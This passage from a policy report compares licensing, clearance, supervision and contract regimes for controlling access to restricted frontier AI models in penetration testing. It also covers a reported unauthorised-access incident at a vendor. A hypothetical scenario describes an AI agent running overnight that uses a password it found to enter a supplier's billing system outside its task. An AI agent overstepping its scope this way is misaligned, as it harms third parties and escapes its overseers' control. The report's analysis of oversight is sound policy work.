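An unlicensed firm also cannot sue a client who refuses to pay for a licensable service. If a licensed firm breaks a condition, the agency can censure it, suspend its licence for up to six months or revoke it. The agency must first give the firm a chance to be heard. The firm can then appeal to a government minister, whose decision is final.

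### The UK's CHECK scheme

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) approves both companies and individual testers through CHECK, a scheme it developed for central government, other public bodies and critical infrastructure. Cradduck (2025), in *A buyer's guide to CHECK in 2025*, explains that CHECK is mandatory for government and public-sector systems with classified data, but any organisation can ask for a CHECK test. A firm outside the scheme can still work for other clients, so CHECK restricts only part of the market.

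The Cyber Scheme's *Becoming a CHECK Provider* sets out what a company needs to join:

- a Cyber Essentials Plus certificate for the systems that hold its customers' data
- at least one qualified team leader
- two recent test reports written by a proposed team leader
- testers who are eligible for government security clearance

The NCSC accepts applications only periodically, so a qualified company may have to wait.

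The UK Cyber Security Council, a professional body, sets the titles that individual testers need. CREST's *CHECK Team Leader and Member requirements are changing* lists deadlines of 31 March 2025 for team leaders to obtain a Principal or Chartered title and 31 March 2026 for other testers to obtain a Practitioner title. Applicants submit evidence of their experience, ethics and professional development. According to CREST, they must also hold a current technical certificate.

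CHECK also makes one team leader accountable for each test, and that person must be available while the test is under way, according to the NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide*. The NCSC reviews test reports, so it can notice poor work by a company it has already approved.

### What each scheme would require of the testing firm

Suppose the testing firm had to comply with each scheme in turn:

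| Scheme | 12 testers | 25 support staff | The firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI driver's licence | A licence for each tester who uses a covered system | A licence for anyone who uses a covered system | No licence |
| Sharma's plan | A licence only for testers who build commercial AI | No licence, unless they build commercial AI | No licence |
| Singapore | No licence, but their names may appear in job records | No licence | A penetration-testing licence and checks on its officers |
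| CHECK | A title, a technical certificate and security clearance for each tester who does CHECK work | No title | NCSC approval and at least one qualified team leader |

If the AI driver's licence covered the restricted model, training all 12 testers would take 60 to 144 working hours. Training the 25 support staff as well would take another 125 to 300 hours, which would be a poor use of time for someone like a bookkeeper who never opens the model.

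Under Sharma's plan, a tester who only used the model would not need a licence, but one who trained a model for a scanning tool that the firm then sold would need one. The board would have to decide whether setting up an agent for a client counted as engineering.

In Singapore, the firm's three managers would face the fit-and-proper test if they were responsible for running the business. The two freelancers would need their own licences to carry out penetration tests, even if they worked beside employees who needed none. The company abroad would need a licence too. The firm would also have to take reasonable steps to make its employees and contractors act honestly, work carefully and use clients' information only for the job.

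### Whether to license the person or the firm

An individual licence makes a person answer for harm, but an employee may have little control over the decision that caused it. Sharma hopes that professional standards would help engineers resist unsafe instructions, and notes that malpractice law can divide responsibility within a large team. A firm usually has more money than an employee to compensate a victim, and it controls the accounts, equipment and deadlines. Under Singapore's law, managers can also be personally guilty of the firm's offence if they should have known about it and failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it. This gives managers a reason to supervise testers, who have no individual licence to lose.

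Neither kind of licence has kept pace with AI. Sharma recommends technical standards as detailed as the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, which took thousands of experts six years to prepare. She argues that professional boards can still adapt faster than legislatures. In Singapore, the agency can change a licence condition after allowing as little as 14 days for objections. Its latest conditions, which contain nothing specific to AI, took longer. It began consulting on them in September 2025, and they took effect in late March 2026.

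An individual licence or ban stays with a tester who changes jobs. If a testing firm dismissed someone for misusing a model, a competitor could check the register before hiring them. Singapore's rules do not prevent the competitor from hiring an unlicensed employee the week after the dismissal. In the UK, testers keep their professional titles but need to work for a CHECK company to use them in the scheme. This could leave a small firm in trouble if its only qualified team leader resigned.

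Established businesses may try to write entry rules that keep competitors out, and the evidence on occupational licensing raises some concern about its effects on prices and employment. The risk would be especially high for AI engineers if most of the experts qualified to sit on a board worked for a few large developers. Sharma suggests appointing equal numbers of practising engineers and people from outside the profession, and having a separate agency enforce the standards. She also relies on a 2015 Supreme Court ruling that exposed state licensing boards to antitrust claims unless the state actively supervised them, but the ruling might not apply to the federal board she proposes.

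Licensing firms can still favour large companies even when a government agency makes the final decision, as in Singapore. Amazon Web Services, Google and several smaller companies responded to the latest consultation by the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore. The agency dropped a plan to require a data-protection certificate after penetration testers said they handled little personal data. It kept the requirement for a cybersecurity certificate despite complaints about the burden on small firms, and promised only to study an easier route for them. Large companies can spread the cost of such a requirement over more clients, so it can favour them even if they did not write it.

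For access to frontier models, licensing firms and registering individual testers makes more sense than doing either alone. The firm should hold the licence because it controls how the model is used and can compensate victims. A register of testers would stop someone banned for misconduct from getting access through a new employer. It could begin with identity checks and disciplinary findings, which would burden small firms less than a new exam.

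A stronger objection to creating a new profession is the time it would take. Singapore passed its Act in 2018 but did not start licensing firms until 2022. A defender's head start with a new model may last only months. Developers could act sooner by accepting existing licences and professional titles as evidence. They would still need to check how an applicant planned to use the model, because a qualification in penetration testing does not show that a firm can control an AI agent.

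## Binding employees who hold no licence

A firm that holds an access licence uses the model through employees who have no licence of their own to lose. Lawmakers in older fields have dealt with this in different ways. American lawyers are responsible for the staff they supervise, and the US government checks each person who can reach certain dangerous pathogens. The UK's financial regulator puts duties directly on bank employees. In England and Wales, the solicitors' regulator can stop law firms from employing a particular person.

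### Supervision by the licence holder

The American Bar Association publishes model rules of professional conduct for lawyers, which the states adapt and enforce. Rule 5.3 covers paralegals, secretaries and other nonlawyers who work for or with a lawyer.

Kansas Courts' *Rule 5.3 Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance* requires partners and other managing lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm has measures giving "reasonable assurance" that a nonlawyer's conduct is compatible with the lawyer's professional obligations. A lawyer who directly supervises the nonlawyer must also make reasonable efforts to ensure that the conduct is compatible with those obligations. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 5.3* (2015) puts the same duty on managing lawyers. A lawyer can break these duties before a nonlawyer does anything wrong,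 because they concern the lawyer's own efforts.

Responsibility for the nonlawyer's actual conduct is narrower. The conduct must be something that would have broken the professional rules if a lawyer had done it. The lawyer is then responsible in any of these situations:

- The lawyer ordered the conduct.
- The lawyer knew about the specific conduct and ratified it.
- The lawyer was a manager at the firm or directly supervised the person, learned of the conduct in time to avoid or reduce the harm, and failed to take reasonable action.

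In the last situation, in the American Bar Association's *Rule 5.3*, a lawyer's responsibility depends on when the lawyer learns what the employee did. If a paralegal sends a client's confidential file to the opposing side on Monday morning, a supervising lawyer who finds out that afternoon and does nothing is responsible for the disclosure. If the lawyer first hears of it a year later, when the damage is beyond repair, this part of the rule does not apply. The lawyer may still have broken the duty to supervise, for example by never teaching the paralegal to check an address.

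Rule 5.3 is easy to apply to a new employee because nobody has to approve them first. It also puts the penalty on someone with a licence to lose. But supervision can become nominal, with a firm writing a policy and collecting signatures without knowing what its staff are doing. A supervisor even has some reason not to look, since responsibility for specific conduct usually depends on knowing about it. The duty to make reasonable efforts is meant to prevent this, but a disciplinary body may not examine those efforts until something has gone wrong.

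### Clearance for each person

Select agents are pathogens and toxins, such as the bacterium that causes anthrax, that the US government controls because of the harm they could do. A laboratory must register to hold them, but its registration does not cover its staff. *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments*, part of the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, requires each person to have approval from the health or agriculture authorities, which can follow only after the Attorney General has carried out a security risk assessment. A laboratory that gives an unapproved person access breaks the rule, and so does the person who accepts it.

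The definition of access includes the ability to gain possession of an agent as well as actual possession. A technician who carries the key to a freezer where an agent is stored therefore needs approval, even if they never open it.

The authorities must refuse anyone in categories set by statute, such as fugitives and people convicted of serious crimes. They may also refuse anyone whom a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of a terrorist offence, of knowing involvement with a violent organisation, or of working for a foreign power. Applicants can appeal. This is a severe test for a junior technician, who could lose their job over a suspicion that no court has examined.

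Because approval takes time, a laboratory can ask the government to speed up an assessment for a good reason, such as a public health emergency or a short visit by a prominent researcher. A person with approval can also ask the authorities to share that status with another registered laboratory for a limited period. A similar arrangement for AI models would let a tester work briefly at a second licensed firm without that firm having to start a new check.

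Approval lasts for up to three years, and an employee's circumstances can change in that time. Someone who passed the check in January could be deep in debt or in contact with a criminal group by June. If employees' start dates are spread evenly and each approval runs for the full term, the average clearance is 18 months old. The laboratory must tell the government immediately when it ends someone's access, and why, but this helps only if the laboratory has noticed a problem or the person has left.

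The government added a partial remedy for the most dangerous agents, which it calls Tier 1. According to the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012), laboratories that hold Tier 1 agents must assess staff before giving them access and monitor them afterwards. Monitoring matters even more for AI models, because an equivalent open-weight model would probably be released long before a three-year renewal came due. For a single restricted model, the useful checks are therefore the initial assessment and the firm's monitoring while the employee uses the model.

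### Duties that fall directly on staff

After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the UK created the Senior Managers and Certification Regime to make people in finance individually accountable. It has applied to banks since 2016 and now covers most other financial firms. Its conduct rules apply to far more people than its checks on senior staff do.

The Financial Conduct Authority's *COCON Code of Conduct* (2026) requires employees to act with integrity and with due skill, care and diligence, to cooperate with regulators, to treat customers fairly and to observe proper standards in the markets. A sixth rule covers good outcomes for retail customers and, where it applies, replaces the duty to treat customers fairly. An employee can break the integrity rule by falsifying a document, misusing a client's confidential information or misleading the employer.

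The rules cover every employee except those who do only certain jobs, including receptionists, cleaners, drivers, security guards, secretaries and computer helpdesk staff. Some workers who are not on the payroll may also count as employees. An instrument from the FCA (2025), in force since September 2026, defines employees to include certain people whose work the firm has the right to supervise, direct or control.

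An employee breaks a rule only if personally culpable, which means acting deliberately or below a reasonable standard in the circumstances. The FCA takes into account what it expects of someone in that person's job. A junior clerk who follows a misleading procedure in good faith therefore has a better defence than the manager who wrote it. Other fields also have rules that apply to individual workers, such as the US nuclear rules on deliberate misconduct and the US audit rules for people associated with an audit firm.

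These duties would achieve little if employees had never read them. Firms must currently tell staff which rules apply and take all reasonable steps to make sure they understand them, including suitable training. A trader might need extra training on market conduct, and someone who serves customers might need more on fair treatment. For staff in jobs that need annual certification, the rules apply even if the firm failed to tell them about the rules. This closes a loophole, but it is hard on employees whose firms were careless.

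Firms must also report breaches that led to disciplinary action, which includes formal written warnings, suspensions, dismissals and pay cuts. According to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), many firms complained in a government consultation that the duty covered trivial matters and that they did not know how regulators used the reports. Most of the named respondents were firms and trade associations, which had an interest in lighter rules, but reports that nobody appears to use are still a poor way to find misconduct.

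### Britain's retreat from annual checks

The government now plans to repeal the statutory duties to train staff and report breaches, leaving regulators to write their own requirements. On 22 October 2026 the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, proposed how they would use that freedom. The FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) had already made smaller changes that took effect between April and September.

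Under the FCA's October proposals, firms would have to tell employees about the conduct rules and the consequences of breaking them, but would no longer have to provide training, according to *SMCR Reform* (2026) by the law firm Macfarlanes. For employees below senior management, firms would report only breaches that led to a final written warning or dismissal. They would have 14 months to do so, instead of reporting every year. Macfarlanes expects many firms to keep their training anyway because it is the most reliable way to inform staff.

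The regulators would also end certification, in which firms confirm every year that staff in potentially harmful roles are fit and proper. The National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026) says that FCA rules would still require firms to check honesty and competence on appointment and whenever they had a reason to. The PRA would still require banks to take reasonable steps to ensure that only people of good repute and integrity do the jobs that now need certification. Staff who no longer need certificates would remain under the conduct rules, as Travers Smith's *FCA SMCR Review* (2026) notes.

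None of these October proposals is in force. The consultation closes on 22 January 2027, and Parliament has not yet passed the necessary bill. The FCA expects to publish final rules in the first half of 2027 and apply them about six months later.

The reforms offer rare evidence on what individual checks cost. Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026) reports that the FCA puts the whole regime's annual compliance cost at £434.5 million and expects it to fall by about 53 per cent. Ending certification accounts for £133 million a year of the saving, or a little under £960 for each of the roughly 139,000 people the regime covers. Some of them are senior managers who need no certificate, so the saving per certified employee would be higher.

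Large firms told the Treasury that annual certification meant thousands of assessments, and several respondents called the certificate a formality. A small minority said it reinforced accountability below senior managers, and some of them feared that standards would be uneven without it, particularly at smaller firms. The FCA's figures measure what firms spend, not how much misconduct the checks prevented, so they do not settle the disagreement.

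The enforcement record does not provide the missing evidence either. Mondaq's *The King's Speech* reported in May 2026 that enforcement against individuals had not noticeably risen, and that there had been no cases under the regime's duty of responsibility, which can hold senior managers accountable for failures in their area. The regime may still have deterred misconduct, but its record provides little evidence that writing down personal duties leads to personal penalties.

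### Shutting out a person who has no licence

A solicitor who steals from a client can lose the right to practise, but a bookkeeper at the same law firm who does so has no licence to lose. Without some further power, the bookkeeper could start work at another law firm a week after being dismissed. Section 43 of the *Solicitors Act 1974* provides that power in England and Wales.

The section applies to anyone who is or was involved in a legal practice but is not a solicitor. The law firm Weightmans points out that this includes people with other legal qualifications, such as barristers and patent agents. An order can be made if the person has a criminal conviction that makes it undesirable for them to be involved in a legal practice, or if they caused or took part in misconduct at a legal practice that was serious enough to make their involvement undesirable. The second ground applies whether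 or not a solicitor also took part in the misconduct.

The Law Society can make the order itself or ask a tribunal to make it. Once an order is in force, no solicitor or recognised law firm may employ or pay the person in connection with legal practice without written permission. In practice the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) exercises the Law Society's powers over this permission, according to the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal. An order can also stop the person from managing a recognised firm or owning a share of one. The Act creates criminal offences connected with these orders.

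Suppose the bookkeeper moved £5,000 of a client's money into a personal account. An order would not stop the bookkeeper from keeping accounts for a restaurant. If another law firm wanted to hire them, the SRA could give permission for a limited period and attach conditions, such as no contact with clients' money. The order is therefore more flexible than a ban, and it places no burden on honest employees.

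An order can still be harsh. The test is whether the Law Society considers the person's involvement "undesirable", and the section sets no automatic end date. Anyone can inspect an order free of charge. The person can ask the tribunal to review it, and the tribunal can cancel, change or confirm it. But the tribunal can confirm the order without hearing the person if it sees no arguable case for a change.

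The bigger practical weakness is that the regulator can exclude an employee only if it learns of the misconduct. A firm that wants to avoid embarrassment may let the employee resign quietly, and the next employer will then find no order against them. Exclusion also happens only after someone has already been harmed.

### Comparing the techniques

| Technique | Cost | Reach | Speed | Effect on junior staff |
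|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence holder answers for staff | Supervisors' time | Everyone who works for the licence holder | Applies from the first day | No professional penalty, although the firm can dismiss them |
| Individual clearance | Rises with every person and renewal | People who have access or could get it | Delays new staff | Intrusive, and suspicion can justify refusal, but they can appeal |
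| Direct duties | Notices, training and reports | Nearly all employees | Applies from the first day | Personal penalties, but only for deliberate or unreasonable conduct |
| Exclusion order | Low, because few people need one | People with a relevant conviction or past misconduct | Follows the harm | Can close a whole field to them, although the regulator can permit particular jobs |

Supervision is the only technique here that could catch a mistake while it is happening, so an access licence should always require it. Clearance can keep out someone with a known history, but it is a poor guide to whether an honest tester will be careless. It makes most sense for the small number of people who could use the model without safeguards. Written duties are practical for everyone, provided they are short. An exclusion order needs an authority that every licence holder recognises, and none exists for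 frontier models, so OpenAI has no obligation to ban a tester whom Anthropic has banned.

The British experience suggests that repeating a full check on every employee each year is a mistake. A firm would do better to check people when they start and again when it has a reason, and to spend the money saved on supervisors who have time to look at the work.

### Who does what at the testing firm

The testing firm could decide whom to clear by borrowing the definition of access from the select agent rules and asking who is able to use the model, whether or not they are supposed to. The 12 testers qualify, and so does the administrator, who creates the accounts and could open one for personal use. The three managers can order the administrator to open an account, so the firm should clear them as well, for a total of 16 people out of 40.

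The other 24 support staff include a cleaner who might pass an unlocked computer at night. Locking the screens would be cheaper and fairer than running a background check on the cleaner. Good physical and technical controls reduce the number of people whose private lives an employer has to examine. Someone who proofreads the final report needs a duty of confidentiality but no clearance to use the model.

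The firm would have to decide how often to repeat the background checks that Anthropic requires. If it adopted the three-year limit for select agents, it would renew five or six clearances a year. It should also close an employee's account on the day they leave.

All 40 employees need a few written rules. They should never use another person's login or ask a tester to run a private job, and they should know whom to tell if they suspect misuse. Half an hour of training each would be enough for the 24 people without access, or 12 hours in total. The 16 with access need to practise, for example by stopping an agent mid-test. Three hours each would add 48 hours. The firm should not copy the FCA's exemption for helpdesk staff, because a person who resets passwords may be able to get into a tester's account.

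Each manager could supervise four testers. To show that the supervision is real, a manager should be able to name the running jobs, explain which systems each job may touch, and stop any of them. A signature on a monthly form would not prove that the manager can do this. One manager also has to be on call whenever agents run overnight, with the technical power to shut them down without asking the tester first.

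A register of testers would be more useful if it allowed conditional permission, as section 43 does. If a firm dismissed a tester for misuse, a competitor might still be allowed to employ that person to write reports, but not to run the restricted model.

### When an agent acts under a tester's credentials

Suppose a tester starts an agent at six in the evening and tells it to look for weaknesses in the hospital's network. At two in the morning, while the tester is asleep, the agent finds a password for a supplier's billing system, logs in and copies some files. The supplier's records show an intrusion, and the developer's records show that the agent was run from the tester's account.

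All four regimes were written with people in mind. Rule 5.3 concerns a nonlawyer's conduct, the British rules apply to employees, and the select agent rules require individuals to be cleared, but an AI agent has no background to check. Rule 5.3 already covers some outside services, since the comments in *Vt. R. Prof. Cond. 5.3* discuss vendors that store clients' information. But those vendors are businesses, which can sign a contract and pay damages, unlike an AI agent.

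One answer would be to treat everything the agent does as the tester's own act. This rule is simple and would make testers think carefully before starting an agent. But it would also punish a tester who had set every limit correctly, and might encourage testers to hide incidents that the firm needs to know about.

A fairer rule would make the firm answer to the developer and the hospital for whatever its agents do, regardless of fault. The firm chose to use agents, earns money from them and can insure against accidents. Individual employees would face discipline only for their own deliberate or unreasonable conduct, which is the FCA's test. In the billing example, the result would depend on what people did before and during the night:

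| What happened | Tester | Manager on call | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent got past limits that the tester had set correctly | Not at fault | Not at fault | Answers for the harm |
| The tester removed the limits to save time | At fault | At fault if poor supervision allowed it | Answers for the harm |
| An alert reached the manager at 2.05, and the manager waited until morning | Not at fault | At fault | Answers for the harm |
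| The firm had no alerts and nobody on call | At fault only if the tester knew and started the agent anyway | No such manager, so fault lies with whoever ran the firm's controls | Answers for the harm |

If the model ignored a limit that the tester had set correctly, the firm might have a claim against the developer, depending on their contract. The hospital should not have to wait for that dispute to end before the firm deals with the damage.

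Rule 5.3's test of knowledge works badly for agents. It makes a supervisor responsible for failing to act in time, but an agent may finish copying the files before an alert reaches anyone. A supervisor who doesn't learn of the problem in time would not be responsible under that part of the rule. For agents, the rule therefore has to rely mostly on the duty to prepare. The firm should block connections to systems outside the job, require a person's approval before the agent uses a newly discovered password, and stop the agent automatically if an alert goes unanswered.

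Supervision can also become nominal when each manager has too many agents to watch. If each of the 12 testers ran five agents, the three managers would have 20 agents each to supervise. Some runs would last longer than a working day, as they did in AISI's Zero Energy test, so a manager could not watch even one of those from start to finish. A sensible limit on the number of agents would depend on how many alerts the person on call can investigate, not on how many accounts the firm has.

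Agents complicate clearance because they let a person use the model without logging in. If an agent takes its tasks from a shared list, anyone who can add to the list can direct the agent. A bookkeeper with permission to edit the list would have access as the select agent rules define it. The firm could clear the bookkeeper, but it would be simpler to let only cleared testers add or approve tasks.

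Each agent should also have its own login, linked to the tester who started it and limited to the systems it needs. If the agent uses the tester's login, the records may not show which of them opened the billing system. A tester would then struggle to prove that the agent did it, and could also falsely blame the agent for something done by hand.

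## Extending duties to contractors and subcontractors

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, a few people in a private online forum reportedly began using Claude Mythos Preview without authorisation. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported this two weeks later, relying on an unnamed source and on documents its reporters had seen.

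### The April 2026 leak

Anthropic confirmed much less than Bloomberg reported. The company said it was investigating a claim of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). Anthropic had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* noted that the vendor's identity was unclear at the time.

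Bloomberg reported the other details. The group had combined the contractor's credentials with information leaked from another company to work out where the model was. It had used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity work, reportedly to avoid detection. It gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which make the central claim credible but reveal little about what else the group did.

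The outcome probably appeared in a Risk Report that Anthropic published on 14 August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic received an outside tip in April and found that a few contractors had used models outside their assigned work. They worked for data-labelling vendors, companies that supply people to rate and correct a model's answers. The two accounts compare as follows:

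| | Reported in April | Disclosed in August |
|---|---|---|
| People involved | A small online group, including one contractor | A few contractors at data-labelling vendors |
| Means of access | A contractor's credentials and leaked information | A flaw that let contractors obtain an API key, a code that gives software access to a model |
| Length of access to Mythos Preview | From 7 April, and still continuing when the story broke on 21 April | About two weeks |
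| Known effects | None beyond the vendor | No theft of model weights, no access to customer data, no breach of core networks |

The dates, model and kind of vendor match, so this is probably the same incident. But The Next Web does not connect the two, and the accounts differ on how the contractors got in.

Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had been open for several weeks, so the company needed earlier detection much more than faster containment.

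The contractors worked for Anthropic's suppliers, so the conditions it set for Glasswing partners would not have stopped them. According to the Risk Report, roughly 50,000 people used Anthropic's models through its human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, with the filters against biological weapons switched off. The vendors vetted these people, and Anthropic concedes that many vendors could not have screened out even the lower of its attacker categories. A security firm now needs a track record to get Red Team Access, whereas before April a malicious person could probably have reached a model without biology filters by getting a job at a vendor.

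Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the contractors' messages for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 conversations, most of them from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly good evidence that little harm occurred, though it depends on the model having flagged the right conversations and doesn't show that the vendors' screening worked.

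Some security specialists thought a leak was inevitable. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, estimated that thousands of people at the approved companies had access to Anthropic's Mythos model (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). He also inferred that China must already have the model, but a leak to hobbyists is weak evidence for that.

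### A ban on sharing access

The simplest way to deal with contractors is to forbid licence holders to share access with them, as OpenAI does in an addendum to its ordinary contract. OpenAI's *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*, the Albanian version of its application form, contains the addendum's English text as it stood in August 2026.

The addendum lets a customer give access only to "its personnel with a valid need". At the invented testing firm, this would cover the 12 testers and the administrator who manages their accounts, but not the bookkeeper. A tester who moves to a sales job should lose access.

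OpenAI also approves the customer's account, its API keys and the logins of specific users. The customer is responsible for everything anyone does with these credentials. If a tester lends a login to a friend who then attacks a bank, the customer is responsible to OpenAI for the attack, even if its managers knew nothing about it.

The customer may not pass these credentials to third parties, or share or sell the capabilities behind them, without OpenAI's written consent. The English wording leaves some doubt about whether the consent exception covers credentials as well as capabilities. OpenAI's Japanese version, *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, puts the phrase about consent before both prohibitions, so the exception probably applies to both.

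The addendum does not define "personnel" or "third parties", so it is unclear which term covers the firm's two freelancers. A freelancer who works on the firm's computers under a manager's direction looks much like personnel, while one who works from home for several clients looks more like a third party. The firm should ask OpenAI for written consent that names both freelancers, because a wrong guess would put the firm in breach. It would need the same consent for the company abroad, which is much harder to describe as personnel.

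Under the addendum, a customer must tell OpenAI "immediately" if it knows of, or reasonably suspects, unauthorised access or use, including unapproved work by an approved user. The customer therefore could not wait for an internal investigation to confirm its suspicions. This duty is stricter than the one in OpenAI's ordinary terms for US government customers, who must give notice "promptly" once they become aware of unauthorised access (OpenAI, 2026).

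The financial terms are severe for a small company. If someone misuses the firm's credentials and a victim makes a claim against OpenAI, the firm must cover OpenAI's costs and damages, with none of the usual limits on its liability. OpenAI can also suspend access without a refund whenever it thinks this necessary. The firm therefore has a strong reason to keep contractors away from the model, but also a reason not to report minor incidents. A developer that wants early reports should treat a firm that reports its own mistake more leniently than one that hides it.

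OpenAI makes an exception for some government work. Contractors, security vendors and other private companies may use its government programme, but only for the approved government task. A contractor that protects an agency's network could use the model there, but would need separate approval to use it on its own network. The programme also covers infrastructure the government has validated as needing protection, which might include some hospitals. The November version of OpenAI's form, *Request Daybreak Access*, includes a question about whether the applicant's work directly supports a government body.

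The other exception is OpenAI's partner programme, under which approved security companies use its models to serve clients without giving those clients a login. This lets clients benefit from a model without increasing the number of people who can control it.

A ban on sharing is clear and easy to impose, but it binds only the customer that agreed to it. The testing firm needs its own contracts to bind a subcontractor and its employees.

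### Passing duties down by contract

The firm can use a flow-down clause to bind the company abroad and anyone that company hires. US defence contracts include a standard clause of this kind, which requires a contractor to report a cyber incident to the Department of Defense within 72 hours of discovering it and to put the same clause into subcontracts that involve protected defence information.

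Suppose OpenAI consents to the company abroad using the restricted model for part of the hospital job. The testing firm could put these terms in its contract with the company:

> 1. Scope. The Contractor may use the Model only to test the Hospital systems listed in Schedule A, and only until the date given there.
> 2. Named people. Only the people listed in Schedule B may use the Model, hold credentials for it or instruct an agent that uses it. They may not share their credentials.
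> 3. Audit. The Contractor must record every session and agent run and keep the records for three years. The Firm and the Developer may inspect the records on two working days' notice, or at once if they suspect misuse.
> 4. Notice. If the Contractor suspects misuse, lost credentials or activity outside Schedule A, it must stop the work and phone the Firm within one hour.
> 5. Subcontracting. The Contractor may not pass this work to anyone else without the Firm's written consent. Any subcontractor must first accept these five terms, which the Firm and the Developer may enforce directly.

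The scope term replaces a general promise to behave lawfully with a list that a manager can check. If the contractor's agent enters a supplier's billing system, the manager can look for that system in Schedule A instead of arguing about whether entering it was a reasonable part of the test. An end date matters because companies often forget to close a contractor's account when a job finishes.

The firm can supervise named people more easily than "the Contractor's staff" because it can match each name to a login and ask the company what checks it ran. The naming requirement also covers anyone who instructs an agent. Replacing a tester who falls ill will take longer, so the firm should approve one or two substitutes in advance.

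The right to audit lets the firm discover misuse that the contractor has missed or concealed, but it does little unless the firm uses it. A manager could pick three agent runs each month and check the systems they accessed against Schedule A. The contractor will reasonably refuse to show records of its work for other clients, which is a good reason to give each job its own workspace.

The notice period has to be short because delays add up. If each company in a chain of three has 24 hours to tell the one above it, OpenAI might not hear of a problem for three days. OpenAI would then struggle to show it had met its own duty to report immediately. The one-hour limit applies to a suspicion, so the contractor doesn't need to establish what happened before it calls. Under the defence clause, subcontractors report incidents directly to the department, which removes a step. An AI developer could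 similarly give everyone in the chain a number to call.

Without the onward duty, the company abroad could hire a freelancer who had made no promises to anyone. The last words of the term are there because, as a rule, only the parties to a contract can enforce it, so the developer could not normally sue a subcontractor two steps away. English law allows an outsider to enforce a term if the contract expressly gives it that right, and American courts generally protect outsiders whom the parties intended to benefit. Other countries have their own rules, so the firm would need advice on the law where the company operates.

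Flow-down clauses become less reliable as the chain of subcontractors gets longer. If nine out of ten companies at each step pass the terms on correctly, about 73 per cent of the people three steps down will be bound by them. The firm can avoid much of this problem by refusing consent to any subcontracting beyond the first company.

The firm might also struggle to recover money from the company abroad. It could require the company to repay any sum the firm owes OpenAI, but a company with ten employees and few assets might close instead. Insurance would protect the firm better than a promise to repay, if an insurer will cover the risk.

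A contract also does little against someone who intends to break it. Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of Acalvio, which sells security technology, told SiliconANGLE after the April leak that "access controls are a policy, not an architecture and policies fail." He has a commercial interest in saying so, but he is right about this sort of case. Credentials that work only on a named person's device, from an approved network, would stop some misuse that a contract would not. The clause is still useful for telling honest people the limits and for recovering losses after a breach.

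### Rules that bind contractors directly

A legislature or regulator can impose a duty on contractors whether or not they have signed anything. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did so in August 1991 with a rule on "Deliberate Misconduct by Unlicensed Persons". Until then, the NRC had mainly acted against the companies that held its licences. If a contractor's welder falsified an inspection record, the NRC could penalise the power company, but no general rule applied to the welder.

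The version for nuclear reactors, 10 CFR 50.5, covers licence holders, their employees, contractors, subcontractors, suppliers, consultants and the employees of all these businesses. A contractor or one of its employees comes under the rule by knowingly providing goods or services that relate to the licensed activity. The rule forbids two things:

- deliberate misconduct that puts a licence holder in breach of its licence or the NRC's rules, or would have done so if nobody had detected it
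- deliberately giving the NRC, a licence holder or one of its contractors information that the person knows to be incomplete or inaccurate in a way that matters to the NRC

Misconduct is deliberate if the person acts intentionally and knows that the act would put the licence holder in breach. It is also deliberate if the person knows that the act violates a contract, purchase order, procedure or policy of the licence holder or a contractor. This gives flow-down clauses more force, because a worker who knowingly breaks a safety term in a private contract may also be breaking a federal rule if the act would put the licence holder in breach.

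Suppose a similar rule applied to access licences, and a tester at the company abroad sold a login knowing that the contract forbade it. The tester would have broken the rule even if the firm blocked the login before the buyer could use it, but a tester who carelessly left a password in a shared folder would not have. The regulator could bar the tester who sold the login from licensed work for several years, whereas neither OpenAI nor the testing firm can bar someone from working across the industry.

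In 1996 the NRC used the rule against a supplier, Thermal Science, which made Thermo-Lag, a material used to protect electrical cables in nuclear plants from fire. The NRC proposed a $900,000 penalty, alleging that the company had deliberately given it inaccurate or incomplete information about tests of the material. Thermal Science sued to stop the NRC, but a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of its lawsuit in 1999.

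Deliberate misconduct can be hard to prove. David Geisen was an engineering manager at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC accused him of knowingly helping to give it false information about earlier inspections, and in 2006 it barred him from licensed work for five years. A jury convicted him of making false statements, but the judge had allowed jurors to convict if he had deliberately avoided learning the truth, whereas the NRC's rule required actual knowledge. The NRC's licensing board lifted the ban in 2009 because the agency's staff had not proved that he knew the information was false.

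This high standard protects junior workers, who may repeat a false statement because a manager told them it was true. It also excludes most accidents, including those caused by a contractor setting an agent's limits badly. The licence holder should be responsible for those accidents, since it can choose a better contractor or supervise the one it has.

Existing criminal law covers only some misuse of AI models. Someone who uses a stolen login may break the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to obtain information do not exceed their authorised access under the Act merely by using it for an improper purpose. A contractor who used an approved login for a private job might therefore commit no offence under the Act, unless the job itself involved breaking into a computer. A rule like the NRC's could cover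 that contractor.

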